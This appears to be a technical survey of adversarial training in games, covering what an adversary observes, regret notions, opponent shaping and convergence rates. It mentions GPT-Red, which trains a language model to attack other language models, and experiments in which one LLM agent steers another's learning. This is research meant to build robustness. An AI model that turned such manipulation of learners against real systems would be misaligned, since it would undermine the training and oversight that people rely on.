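# What an Adversary Should Observe During Adversarial Training in Games

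## The training game and the channels that inform an adversary

Adversarial training is a method for making a learning system robust. The system plays repeatedly against an opponent whose training rewards it for making the system fail, and the system learns from each failure the opponent finds. The method draws on game theory and on robust control, the branch of engineering that designs controllers to withstand the worst disturbance within some limit. Researchers have used it on systems including simulated robots and language models. They call the system the protagonist, victim, target or defender, depending on the paper. Here, "learner" covers all of these terms, and "adversary" means the opponent.

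The designer of such training has to decide what the adversary can observe. It might see the result of every exchange, the learner's moves, or the numbers inside the learner's network, or it might see almost nothing while a training algorithm adjusts it from outside. This choice affects which weaknesses the adversary finds, and the learner only gets practice defending those.

### The loop

In each round, the adversary acts and the learner responds, though in many games they move simultaneously. The rules then turn the two moves into a score for each side. A match, which reinforcement learning calls an episode, is a series of rounds with no retraining in between. After a batch of matches, a training algorithm changes the parameters of one or both players to make moves that scored well more likely, and the next batch begins.

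In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) built a version of this loop for simulated robots. In one task, the learner controls a one-legged hopper and the adversary pushes on its foot. At every time step, both players receive the hopper's joint angles and velocities and act simultaneously. The algorithm freezes the adversary while it updates the learner over several batches of matches, then freezes the learner and updates the adversary the same way, and repeats the cycle. Pinto and colleagues keep retraining the adversary because a learner that faces one fixed opponent could overfit to that opponent's pushes.

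In self-play, both players train at the same time. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) used self-play to train an OpenAI language model to attack other language models. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) updated only the adversary, and the learner was a finished robot controller with frozen weights. Training only the adversary is an attack, which becomes adversarial training once the learner also trains on what the adversary found.

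### Matching pennies

A children's coin game illustrates the basic terms. The learner lays down a coin, heads or tails up, and the adversary guesses which. If the guess is right, the adversary gains 1 and the learner loses 1. If it is wrong, the reverse happens. This is a zero-sum game because the two scores always add up to zero.

A player who always does the same thing is easy prey here, so it pays to randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over moves, from which the player draws its actual move. Say the learner plays heads with probability $p$ and the adversary guesses heads with probability $q$. The guess is right with probability $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$ and wrong otherwise, and a little algebra gives the adversary's average gain per round:

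$$(2p-1)(2q-1)$$

A best response is a strategy that scores highest against a given strategy of the opponent. If the coin is more likely to land heads, the adversary's best response is to guess heads every time, for an average gain of $2p-1$ a round. At $p = 1/2$ the first factor is zero, so every way of guessing earns zero on average. The same is true for the learner when $q = 1/2$. So when both players randomise evenly, each is playing a best response to the other, and neither can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call such a pair of strategies a Nash equilibrium. The average score at the equilibrium, here 0, is the value of the game. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with two players and finitely many moves has a value, which each side can secure no matter what the other does.

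Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose the alternating loop runs on matching pennies and each update is a best response to the opponent's current strategy. The adversary starts by always guessing heads, so the learner switches to always playing tails. The adversary then switches to tails, the learner goes back to heads, and the cycle repeats forever. Each update beats the opponent's current strategy but loses to the opponent's next one. Smaller steps slow the cycle but don't necessarily end it. *UACER* (2025), a more recent method for the robot setting, uses the same alternation (adversary first, then learner) and was designed partly to deal with the instability it causes.

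### Robustness and the duality gap

The chase also shows why a learner's score against its current adversary is a poor measure of robustness. A learner that always plays heads wins every round against an adversary that always guesses tails, but it would lose every round if the adversary switched to guessing heads.

Robustness is about the worst opponent the learner might meet, and the threat model defines the possible opponents by stating what they know and can do in deployment. Gleave and colleagues, for instance, assumed an attacker who controls the body of the other robot in a two-player game. The attacker could play against the learner without limit and watch how it acts, but could not see its weights or activations. This is black-box access; white-box access adds the internal state. Pinto and colleagues instead limited the force that the adversary may apply. If the adversary can apply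 no force, their method reduces to ordinary training, and if it can apply too much, it can always stop the learner from doing its task, which teaches the learner little.

Write $T$ for the set of strategies open to opponents in the threat model. A learner's robustness is then its worst-case loss,

$$\max_{\text{adversary} \in T} \; \text{loss}(\text{learner}, \text{adversary}),$$

and the lower this number, the more robust the learner. In matching pennies it comes to $|2p-1|$, which is zero only for a fair coin.

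Giving opponents extra information, with nothing else changed, can't lower the worst-case loss, because an opponent can always ignore what it sees. This argument assumes the best possible opponent. Training may produce a much weaker one, and extra information can change how much weaker it is. The adversary in training also doesn't need to have exactly the information that the threat model gives opponents in deployment. For example, a designer can let it read the learner's activations even if no real attacker could.

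Theorists usually track a related number, the duality gap, which measures how far a pair of strategies is from equilibrium. Let $x$ be the learner's mixed strategy, $y$ the adversary's, and $A$ the table of the learner's losses for each pair of moves. Zhang (2026), in *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions*, defines the gap as

$$\text{Gap}(x,y) = \max_{y'} x^\top A y' - \min_{x'} x'^\top A y.$$

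The maximum term is the learner's worst-case loss, meaning its loss if the adversary switched to a best response. The minimum term is the lowest loss the learner could reach by switching to its own best response against the current adversary. The difference is the sum of what each player could gain by changing strategy alone, and it is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium.

For matching pennies the gap is $|2p-1| + |2q-1|$. If the learner plays a fair coin and the adversary always guesses heads, the gap is 1, due entirely to the adversary, because the learner is already perfectly robust. A small gap is therefore a stricter condition than robustness. The learner can always hold its loss to the value of the game or below, so the term with the minimum never exceeds the value, and the learner's worst-case loss is at most the value plus the gap. A small gap thus guarantees a robust learner, at least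 against every strategy in the table, but a large gap is inconclusive until we know which player is responsible for it.

Modelling a robot requires a Markov game, because the effect of each move depends on the moves before it. A Markov game adds a state, such as the position and speed of every joint, which changes with the moves of both players. A strategy becomes a policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state. Each time step yields a reward, and each player tries to maximise the sum of its rewards over the match, usually with later ones discounted. In the zero-sum version, the adversary's reward is the negative of the learner's. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) states the standard result that an equilibrium exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Pinto and colleagues judged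 it prohibitive to calculate the equilibrium exactly, since the computation required grows exponentially with the number of actions, so they used the alternating loop as an approximation.

### Observation and reward

An adversary can get feedback through observations or rewards, and the word "feedback" tends to obscure the difference. An observation is part of the adversary's input and arrives before it acts, so it can change the next move. A reward is a number that the training algorithm uses afterwards to update the adversary's parameters, and the adversary need not receive it as input.

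The simplest training rule in reinforcement learning keeps the two visibly apart. After a match with total reward $R$, the algorithm changes the adversary's parameters $\theta$ like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, R \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a_t$ on observation $o_t$, and $\alpha$ is a small step size. The policy takes the observation as input but not the reward, which only scales the step. A positive $R$ makes the actions of that match more likely on the same observations, and a negative $R$ makes them less likely. Algorithms used in practice control the step size more carefully, but they use the observation and reward in the same way. In the pseudocode of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary's policy takes only the state as input, and the rewards go to a separate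 policy optimizer.

Ringer (2022), in *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, describes training from the model's side to show that the model is never given a reward. Ringer imagines the model waking in an environment with no memories, taking some actions, losing consciousness, and waking again with no memories and slightly altered habits. Ringer prefers to think of reward as a means of selection, closer to breeding dogs that sit on command than to giving a dog biscuits. The essay restates part of an earlier one, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which proposes replacing the suggestive word "reward" with "cognition-updater".

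This is the usual set-up, but a designer can also feed rewards back in as input. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) did so with a single agent. At each step, the agent's network received the new state, its own last action, the last reward and a flag for whether the episode had ended. The network's memory carried over from one episode to the next as long as the task stayed the same. The reward could therefore change the agent's behaviour within a few steps as input, while also changing the weights slowly, over many tasks, as the training signal. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, calls these fast adaptation in the network's hidden state and slow learning in the weights.

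In matching pennies, the policy of an adversary with no input is a single number, $q$. It guesses heads with the same probability in every round of a match, and only an update between matches can change that probability. An adversary that remembers how the coin fell in earlier rounds has a separate $q$ for each possible history, of which there are $2^k$ after $k$ rounds. It can therefore change how it guesses during a match without a parameter update. Game theorists call an opponent adaptive if it reacts to the learner's past moves, and oblivious if it fixes its behaviour in advance. Within a single match, an adversary with no input is oblivious, however much it has been trained.

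An adversary that is not shown its reward may still be able to infer the outcome from the rest of its input. In the robot games of Gleave and colleagues, the adversary received a reward only at the end of the match, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. But it could see the position of the learner's joints throughout, so it could tell that the learner was on its back long before the reward arrived. To know what an adversary can react to, one has to check what can be inferred from everything in its input.

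### What the designer controls

There are five channels to set. Four of them carry observations, and the last concerns the reward.

- The learner's current move: the adversary may choose after seeing the state of the game and the learner's action, after seeing the state alone, or before seeing either, three timings that Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines for an adversary who controls how the environment responds.
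- Past outcomes: the adversary's input may include the results of earlier rounds, with a memory to hold them, much as the agent of Duan and colleagues received its past rewards.
- The learner's internal state: Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, add to the adversary's view of the world the learner's probabilities for its next action, its estimate of how well it is doing, and the activations of its network.
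- Trial runs: the adversary may try an attack on the learner and revise it before the attempt that counts, as GPT-Red does.
- The quantity that the reward measures: the designer may score the adversary on winning the match, on the exact negative of the learner's reward at every step, or on some narrower kind of failure.

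## Seeing round outcomes or being trained on reward alone

Training can turn an adversary with no input into a strong opponent, but that adversary can't change how it plays from one match to the next. How much this matters depends on whether the learner has the same weakness in every match. Matching pennies is simple enough that we can calculate the effect.

### A bias that varies between matches

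Suppose the learner has a hidden bias that varies between matches. It plays heads 60% of the time in half of its matches and tails 60% of the time in the other half. A neural network could behave like this if, for instance, a random starting state biased its play for a whole match.

An adversary without input or memory guesses heads with a fixed probability $q$. It gets an average reward of $0.2(2q-1)$ per round in heads-leaning matches and $-0.2(2q-1)$ in tails-leaning ones. These cancel for every $q$, so training favors no value of $q$ on average. A batch with more heads-leaning matches will push $q$ up a little, and a later batch with more tails-leaning matches will push it back down.

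The learner gets no useful training signal either. Say $q$ has drifted to 0.7. The learner now loses 0.08 a round in heads-leaning matches and wins 0.08 in tails-leaning ones. In both it would do better to play heads less often, so an update might move it from 60% and 40% heads to 58% and 38%. This lowers its average probability of heads but leaves the 20-point gap between the two kinds of match. Against memoryless adversaries, the learner's worst-case loss is $|2\bar p-1|$, where $\bar p$ is its probability of heads averaged over all matches. By that measure, a learner that plays only heads in half its matches and only tails in the rest is perfectly robust.

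Suppose the adversary now sees how each coin fell and remembers it. A head is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely in a heads-leaning match as in a tails-leaning one, and the reverse is true for a tail. After $h$ heads and $t$ tails, the odds that the match leans towards heads are therefore $1.5^{\,h-t}$ to 1, and the best guess is whichever side has come up more often. After 25 outcomes, this guess is right about 85% of the time, so the adversary earns $0.2 \times 0.85 - 0.2 \times 0.15 = 0.14$ a round. If it knew the bias for certain, it would earn the maximum of 0.2.

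| Outcomes seen so far | Adversary names the bias correctly | Average gain in the next round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 0.04 |
| 9 | 73% | 0.09 |
| 25 | 85% | 0.14 |
| 101 | 98% | 0.19 |

The gain averages a little under 0.1 over a 25-round match, including the adversary's early guesses. The advantage is smaller in short matches because the adversary spends much of the match learning about its opponent.

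Reward still matters here because an untrained adversary has no reason to count heads. It learns to count only because counting earns more over many matches. Once it does, the learner loses in both kinds of match and can stop losing only by moving the share of heads in each towards 50%, which it had no pressure to do before.

If the learner instead plays heads 60% of the time in every match, reward alone is enough. The adversary's gain is $0.2(2q-1)$ in every match, so each update pushes $q$ up until the adversary always guesses heads and earns the full 0.2 from the first round. Reward is therefore enough for weaknesses that persist across matches, but to exploit weaknesses that vary between matches, the adversary needs to see outcomes or something else that reveals the variation. For example, any flaw in the frozen robot controllers that Gleave and colleagues attacked was present in every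 match, so training on reward alone could exploit it.

Counting also has a weakness, because a learner that knows the adversary's rule can exploit it. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents whose behaviour depends only on how often the other side has played each move. The majority-guessing adversary is one of these. The learner plays heads, which puts heads in the lead, then plays tails while the adversary guesses heads. The count is now level, so the adversary has to guess at random, and the cycle repeats. The learner breaks even on average in the odd rounds and wins all the even ones, for an average of 0.5 a round. The paper gives exact algorithms for such deception when the game has few moves or the opponent's memory is small. It also proves that, in general games, even approximating the best deception is NP-hard (intractable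 in the worst case, on the usual assumptions) if the opponent best-responds to its counts.

This is a problem for training because a learner can raise its score by exploiting the counter. Strict alternation is close to the least robust way to play this game, since anyone who looks at the last two tosses can beat it. An adversary that uses the order of the outcomes as well as the totals would prevent this particular exploit.

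### External regret and policy regret

Online learning theory describes in general terms what a reacting adversary can do to a learner. In each round $t$, the learner picks a move $x_t$ and suffers a loss $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ between 0 and 1, where the adversary chooses the function $f_t$. If the adversary is oblivious, the loss depends only on the current move $x_t$. If it has memory $m$, the loss depends on the current move and the $m$ moves before it. If it is adaptive, the loss may depend on the whole history of moves.

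The usual yardstick for a learner is regret, its loss compared with that of the best single move held throughout. Against an adaptive adversary there are two ways to make the comparison. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, set the standard one, external regret, beside an alternative they call policy regret. With $X_t$ for the learner's possibly random move in round $t$, external regret is

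$$R_{\text{ext}}(T) = \max_{y}\; \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},X_t) - f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y)\Big]$$

and policy regret is

$$R_{\text{pol}}(T) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t) \;-\; \min_{y}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y).$$

External regret and policy regret differ in the history given to $f_t$. Under external regret, the learner hypothetically plays $y$ while the adversary still reacts to the moves the learner actually made. Under policy regret, the learner plays $y$ for the whole match and the adversary reacts to $y$. The two are equal against an oblivious adversary.

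A learner can keep external regret low against an adaptive adversary by playing badly. Suppose one move causes the adversary to assign a loss of 1 to every move in the next round. A learner that keeps repeating this move loses almost every round, but so does every alternative it is compared with, so its external regret does not grow. Arora and colleagues describe this as learning to make one's competitors look bad.

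Policy regret also connects directly to robustness. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, consider an adversary that sees the learner's current policy and responds with the most damaging policy available. Against this adversary, the learner's policy regret is the sum over all matches of its worst-case loss minus the value of the game. In matching pennies, with mixed strategies as the alternatives, each round adds $|2p-1|$.

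### An adversary that reacts to the first move forever

Arora and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee low policy regret against an adversary with unlimited memory. Whatever algorithm the learner uses, it plays some move $y$ first with positive probability $p$. The adversary assigns a loss of 0 in round 1. In every later round, it assigns a loss of 1 if the learner's first move was $y$, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over $T$ rounds is $p(T-1)$, but it would have had zero loss if it had played any other single move throughout. Its policy regret is therefore at least $p(T-1)$, which grows linearly with $T$. With $k$ moves available, the adversary can choose $y$ so that $p$ is at least $1/k$, which makes the regret at least $(T-1)/k$.

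The loss in each round of this game does not depend on the move made in that round, so no other move would have done better. External regret is therefore zero and does not measure any of the damage.

The adversary in the proof chooses the losses freely, but a version of the argument also works in matching pennies, where the rules fix the losses. Suppose the learner is at least as likely to play heads as tails in the first round. If it plays heads, the adversary guesses at random for the rest of the match. If it plays tails, the adversary guesses heads in every later round. A learner that always played tails would win every round after the first, but the actual learner misses this chance at least half the time, so its policy regret is again proportional to $T$. Yet it may be choosing heads and tails with equal probability and losing nothing on average. In a zero-sum game with a fixed table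 of losses, then, high policy regret can mean only that the learner missed opportunities that no sensible adversary would offer. High policy regret is more worrying in games where an early mistake can't be undone, such as a robot match in which the learner has fallen over.

### Adversaries with limited memory

If the adversary forgets earlier moves, the learner can recover from a bad start. Arora and colleagues turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret by splitting the rounds into batches of length $\tau$. The learner draws one move per batch, plays it for all $\tau$ rounds, and passes the average loss to the original algorithm as the loss for a single round.

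Once the learner has held a move for $m$ rounds, an adversary with memory $m$ has forgotten everything else and reacts as if the learner had played that move all along. Only the first $m$ rounds of a batch carry traces of the previous one. There are about $T/\tau$ batches, so these rounds cost at most $Tm/\tau$ in total. If the original algorithm has external regret $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

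$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau,$$

where the last term covers leftover rounds. Good algorithms have $R(J)$ of order $\sqrt J$, which makes the first term of order $\sqrt{T\tau}$. Longer batches raise the first term and lower the second. The best compromise is a batch length of order $T^{1/3}$, and the total is then of order $T^{2/3}$.

Arora and colleagues give the constants for EXP3, a standard algorithm for learners that see only the payoff of the move they made. With two moves, a memory of one round and a million rounds of play, the batches are about 47 rounds long and the main term of the bound is about 43,000, or 0.04 per round.

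The guarantee can be weak because it compares the learner only with strategies that repeat a single move forever. If an adversary in matching pennies always guesses the learner's previous move, the batched learner loses nearly every round of every batch. Its policy regret is still tiny, because always playing heads or always playing tails would also lose nearly every round, even though alternating between them would win every time.

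In *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026) therefore allow alternatives that themselves react to the history. Their example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting in any single round but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Two learners with low external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players that copy each other's last move (tit-for-tat) earn 0.6 each, even though their external regret is high because they don't defect.

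With the stronger comparison, Liu and colleagues prove that limits on the opponent's memory are unavoidable, and that limiting how many rounds it can look back isn't enough. An opponent that can look back only one round can still carry information forward in its own moves. In matching pennies, for example, the adversary can copy the learner's first coin as its second guess, then keep repeating its own last guess. Its guesses then depend on the first coin forever, even though it never looks back more than one round. (Arora and colleagues rule this out by applying the memory limit directly to how losses depend on the learner's past moves.) Liu and colleagues instead require the influence of old events to fade. If two histories agree on their recent part, the opponent's move probabilities must agree up to a factor that approaches 1 exponentially fast as the recent part gets longer.

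For robots and other learners with a changing state, it isn't enough that the adversary has a short memory. Nguyen-Tang and Arora show that in Markov games, if the way such an adversary reacts may change from match to match, the number of matches the learner needs can grow exponentially with the length of a match. Even if the reaction is fixed but otherwise arbitrary, the learner may have to try out its policies one at a time, and there can be exponentially many. Nguyen-Tang and Arora achieve policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ only when the adversary has a short memory and a fixed reaction, and also responds similarly to similar policies. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, Arora (2026) extends the $\sqrt T$ rate to games where neither side sees the full state, proves that no algorithm can improve on that dependence on $T$, and covers adversaries whose memories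 fade geometrically.

Arora assumes that the adversary's response varies smoothly with the learner's policy. An exact best response in matching pennies breaks this assumption, because it jumps from always-tails to always-heads as $p$ passes one half. A partly trained adversary might well be smoother.

### Switching costs

The learner's own feedback matters even against a mildly adaptive adversary. In *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir study an adversary that fixes its losses in advance but adds 1 to the learner's loss whenever the learner changes its move. The adversary only needs to remember the learner's previous move. A learner with full information, which sees after each round the loss every move would have given, can keep its policy regret over $T$ rounds to order $\sqrt T$. A learner that sees only the loss from its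 own move can't do better than order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, regret is on the scale of 1,000 in the first case and 10,000 in the second.

The lower bound comes from a sequence of losses designed to hide the better move. The loss of move 1 follows a random walk, going up or down by a random amount of about 1 each round. The loss of move 2 follows the same walk, shifted up or down by the small amount $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that stays with one move sees only a random walk and learns nothing about the shift. If it switches, it can compare the two moves, but the walk has meanwhile taken a step much larger than the shift. Averaging out noise of size 1 to detect a shift of size $T^{-1/3}$ takes about $T^{2/3}$ comparisons, and each one requires a switch. A learner that switches less often never finds the better move and loses an extra $T^{-1/3}$ a round, which again adds up to $T^{2/3}$.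 With full information, the learner can read off the shift in the first round.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues then show that a memory of two rounds removes this advantage. The adversary delays the game above by one round, so the current loss depends only on the learner's previous two moves. Both current moves then have the same loss, and seeing the losses of all the current moves no longer helps. Learners that are told how the adversary would have reacted to different past moves get back to $\sqrt T$.

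| What the adversary's losses depend on | Learner sees only its own payoff | Learner sees the loss of every current move |
|---|---|---|
| Current move only (oblivious) | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| The same, plus a charge for switching | $T^{2/3}$ | $\sqrt T$ |
| Last two or more moves, in any way | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Entire history | $T$ | $T$ |

The table gives the best policy regret a learner can guarantee against the worst adversary of each type, ignoring logarithmic factors and assuming bounded memory in the third row. These rates don't measure how fast two players approach equilibrium when both are learning.

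### Steering the learner across its updates

If the adversary's memory spans the learner's training updates as well as moves, it can see how the learner changes in response to the adversary's play, and can choose its moves to influence those changes. Researchers call this opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* defines as acting to manipulate the other player's learning dynamics, and so its later behaviour.

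An adversary can exploit a gradient learner in matching pennies by steering its updates. After each match, the learner shifts its probability of heads against the slope of its loss, $p \leftarrow p - 2\alpha(2q-1)$, with step size $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha = 0.05$ and the learner starts at the fair coin. The adversary guesses heads for a whole match and gains nothing, but the update moves the learner to $p = 0.4$. In the next match the adversary guesses tails and earns 0.2 a round, and the update returns the learner to 0.5. Repeating these two matches earns 0.1 a round on average, or $2\alpha$ in general, from a learner that was perfectly robust at the start. An adversary rewarded for one match at a time has no reason to start this cycle, because every guess against a fair coin has an expected score of zero.

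Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, train an adversary, the shaper, to find such schemes by itself. They treat a sequence of matches as one larger game. Each step is a whole match, after which the learner updates, and the shaper's reward is its total over 100 steps. In matching pennies, the shaper receives both players' policies from the previous match and outputs its own policy for the next. It earned 0.20 a step against a gradient learner by driving the learner's policy around a cycle and staying one step ahead. LOLA, an earlier method, uses the learner's update rule to calculate how its play will affect only the next update. It earned 0.02 and drifted to the equilibrium, where there is nothing to win. In a more complex grid game, the shaper received only records of past play and still did far better than a standard reinforcement learner.

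In zero-sum games, this has a limit. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that if the learner's external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds $T$, no opponent can average more than the value of the game per round in the long run. A learner with low external regret does about as well as the best fixed reply to the frequencies of the opponent's moves, and the best reply to any mixture of moves holds the opponent to the value or less. So low external regret is enough to protect the learner here, even though external regret is a flawed measure against adaptive adversaries.

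Over a finite number of rounds, though, an opponent can still gain something extra. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculate how much it can gain against multiplicative weights, a common algorithm that favours moves in proportion to the exponential of their past success. In most games of interest, an opponent that knows the update rule gains an extra amount of order $\eta T$ over $T$ rounds, where $\eta$ is the learner's step size. As in the coin example, it splits an equilibrium strategy into two strategies that average out to it and alternates between them. For payoffs between −1 and 1 and a learner with $m$ moves, the total extra gain is at most $\log(m)/\eta + \eta T/2$. With two moves, 10,000 rounds and $\eta = 0.01$, this bound is about 120, or 0.012 a round. If the designer leaves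 $\eta$ at 0.5, the bound is about 0.25 a round and doesn't shrink with time. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs opponents that reach the classical upper limit on the learner's regret, up to constant factors, for a wider family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights.

Outside zero-sum games, an opponent can exceed the ceiling. Deng and colleagues describe games in which an opponent keeps earning more than it could by announcing a strategy and letting the learner best-respond. This works against algorithms that mostly play whichever move has done best on average so far. It doesn't work against a learner with low swap regret, a stricter standard under which the learner could not have gained much by replacing one move with another every time it played the first. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) follows this analysis and makes the same distinction between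 learners. The distinction applies to adversarial training whenever the adversary's reward isn't the exact negative of the learner's.

Most deep reinforcement learning has no regret guarantee, and the damage can be much larger. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) had two copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, play repeated matching pennies. The learner saw the rules and the most recent pair of moves, and updated its weights after every match of 20 rounds. The shaper also saw a running count of all the outcomes, which continued through five matches and so spanned the learner's updates. It updated its weights only after the fifth match, based on its total reward. It never saw the learner's weights or update rule.

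After training, the shaper won 0.99 (±0.01) per round, almost the maximum of 1. When two ordinary learners trained against each other, the average was −0.03 (±0.09), which is consistent with zero. The learner's starting point hardly affected the result. The shaper earned 0.96, 0.99 and 0.99 when the learner's initial probability of heads was near 75%, 50% and 25%. Pooled over the runs, heads–heads and tails–tails came up about equally often, so the learner's coin looked fair overall even though the shaper guessed nearly every toss. This adversarial training failed badly, because the learner finished far less robust than a fair coin.

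Garcia Segura and colleagues also ran a control to see whether the extra observations alone explained the result. They gave one ordinary learner the outcome counts from the current match only, reset after each match, and it earned −0.05, again indistinguishable from zero. But this player was also rewarded match by match, so the control can't show whether the shaper's result came from its long memory or its long-range reward. The coin example suggests that a shaper needs a reward that covers several matches and some way to track the learner's progress. The learner in the main experiment also had a learning rate less than half of the shaper's, which may have made it easier to shape.

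A designer who wants the adversary to see outcomes without steering the learner can copy the control by clearing the adversary's memory after each match and rewarding it for one match at a time. This works as long as the learner changes only between matches. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and Nasser (2026) trained sequence models against a varied set of partners and found that the models learned to adapt to each partner within a single episode, without changing their weights. This adaptation made the models vulnerable to extortion, and the other player learned to exploit it without separately observing training updates. An adversary can therefore steer this kind of learner using only the outcomes of one match.

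## How feedback sets the speed of learning in repeated games

Low regret limits how much a reacting opponent can take from a learner, but how long the two need to train depends heavily on what each player finds out after each round.

Suppose a learner and an adversary repeatedly play a zero-sum game in which each chooses among $d$ moves every round. Neither knows the table of losses $A$, and chance affects the result of every round. With payoff-only feedback (also called bandit feedback), a player learns only its own payoff for the move it made. With observed-move feedback, it also learns the opponent's move. With gradient feedback, it learns how each of its moves would have done on average against the opponent's current mixed strategy. If the learner plays the mixed strategy $x$ against the adversary's $y$, its expected loss is $x^\top A y$, and gradient feedback gives it the gradient with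 respect to $x$, which is the vector $Ay$.

In matching pennies, a player who knows the rules can work out the opponent's move from its own payoff, but in an unknown game it usually can't. When a learner loses a round, the payoff doesn't show whether it chose a bad move, met an unusual reply or was unlucky.

The players in these games update after every round, and the feedback goes to the learning algorithm. A designer can therefore log the learner's moves and use them to update the adversary without including them in the adversary's observations during a match.

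### Last iterates and averages

Theorists call the strategy a player uses in a given round an iterate. The last iterate is the current strategy, and the average iterate is the mean of all strategies so far. The two can be very different. In the best-response loop in matching pennies, the learner's average strategy is to play heads and tails with equal probability, but a designer who deploys the final checkpoint gets a learner that always plays heads or always plays tails.

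Averages are much easier to bring to equilibrium. Write $\bar x$ and $\bar y$ for the average strategies after $T$ rounds. Then

$$T \cdot \text{Gap}(\bar x, \bar y) = \max_{y'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t^\top A y' \;-\; \min_{x'} \sum_{t=1}^{T} x'^\top A y_t .$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the two players' external regrets, because their actual losses cancel. If both regrets grow like $\sqrt T$, the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks like $1/\sqrt T$. The strategies played in each round needn't converge. *Uncoupled and Convergent Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2023) lists two copies of EXP3 playing each other as an example.

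A designer could deploy the average strategy if it were a short list of probabilities. Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Harder Path* that it isn't clear how to compute the average with neural networks. Averaging the weights of two networks doesn't average their behaviour. In a matrix game, one could store every checkpoint and draw one at random each round, but this takes a lot of memory with large networks. The last iterate also matters, according to Zhang, because a system that keeps learning after deployment meets real opponents with its current strategy.

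### Rates for the three kinds of feedback

*Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (Hait, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved the first last-iterate rate for observed moves that holds in every zero-sum matrix game without game-specific constants. The table compares it with the best rates for the other two kinds of feedback, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of moves.

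| Feedback | Gap of the average after $t$ rounds | Gap of the last iterate | Rounds until the last iterate has gap 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | $t^{-1}$ | $t^{-1}$ | 10 |
| Observed moves | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/2}$ | 100 |
| Payoff only, in expectation | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/3}$ | 1,000 |
| Payoff only, with high probability | $t^{-1/2}$ | $t^{-1/4}$ | 10,000 |

A rate in expectation limits the gap averaged over many training runs. A rate with high probability limits it in nearly every run.

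Payoff-only feedback slows learning only when the strategies actually played have to be good, not just their average. A small game from Fiegel and colleagues shows why. The entries in its payoff matrix are the probabilities that the learner loses a round.

| | Adversary's move 1 | Adversary's move 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner's move 1 | $2/3 - \varepsilon$ | $1/3 + \varepsilon$ |
| Learner's move 2 | $1/3$ | $2/3$ |

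In equilibrium, the adversary plays both moves equally often, whatever $\varepsilon$ is, while the learner plays move 1 half of the time if $\varepsilon = 0$ and about 59% of the time if $\varepsilon = 0.05$. But when the adversary plays this way, both of the learner's moves lose exactly half the time for every $\varepsilon$, so the learner can't infer $\varepsilon$ from its payoffs.

Now suppose the adversary is slightly off balance and plays move 1 with probability $1/2 + \delta$. The learner's move 1 then loses with probability $1/2 + \delta/3 - 2\delta\varepsilon$, where only the last term depends on $\varepsilon$. If $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are both 0.05, this term is 0.005, and detecting it through win-or-lose noise takes about 10,000 plays of move 1. A learner that sees the adversary's moves needs only about 90 plays, because it can measure the loss rate for each pair of moves separately,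 and there the effect is the full $\varepsilon$ of 0.05. As the adversary plays better, $\delta$ shrinks and the learner can find out less from payoffs alone.

Both payoff-only rates follow from this game. If the gap must be about $g$ in every round, $\delta$ can be at most about $g$. The signal then has size $g^2$ and takes $1/g^4$ rounds to detect, which gives the $t^{-1/4}$ rate. If only the expected gap must be $g$, the adversary can play very lopsidedly in a fraction $g$ of the rounds. Each of those rounds gives a signal of size $g$, so the learner needs $1/g^2$ of them, or $1/g^3$ rounds in total.

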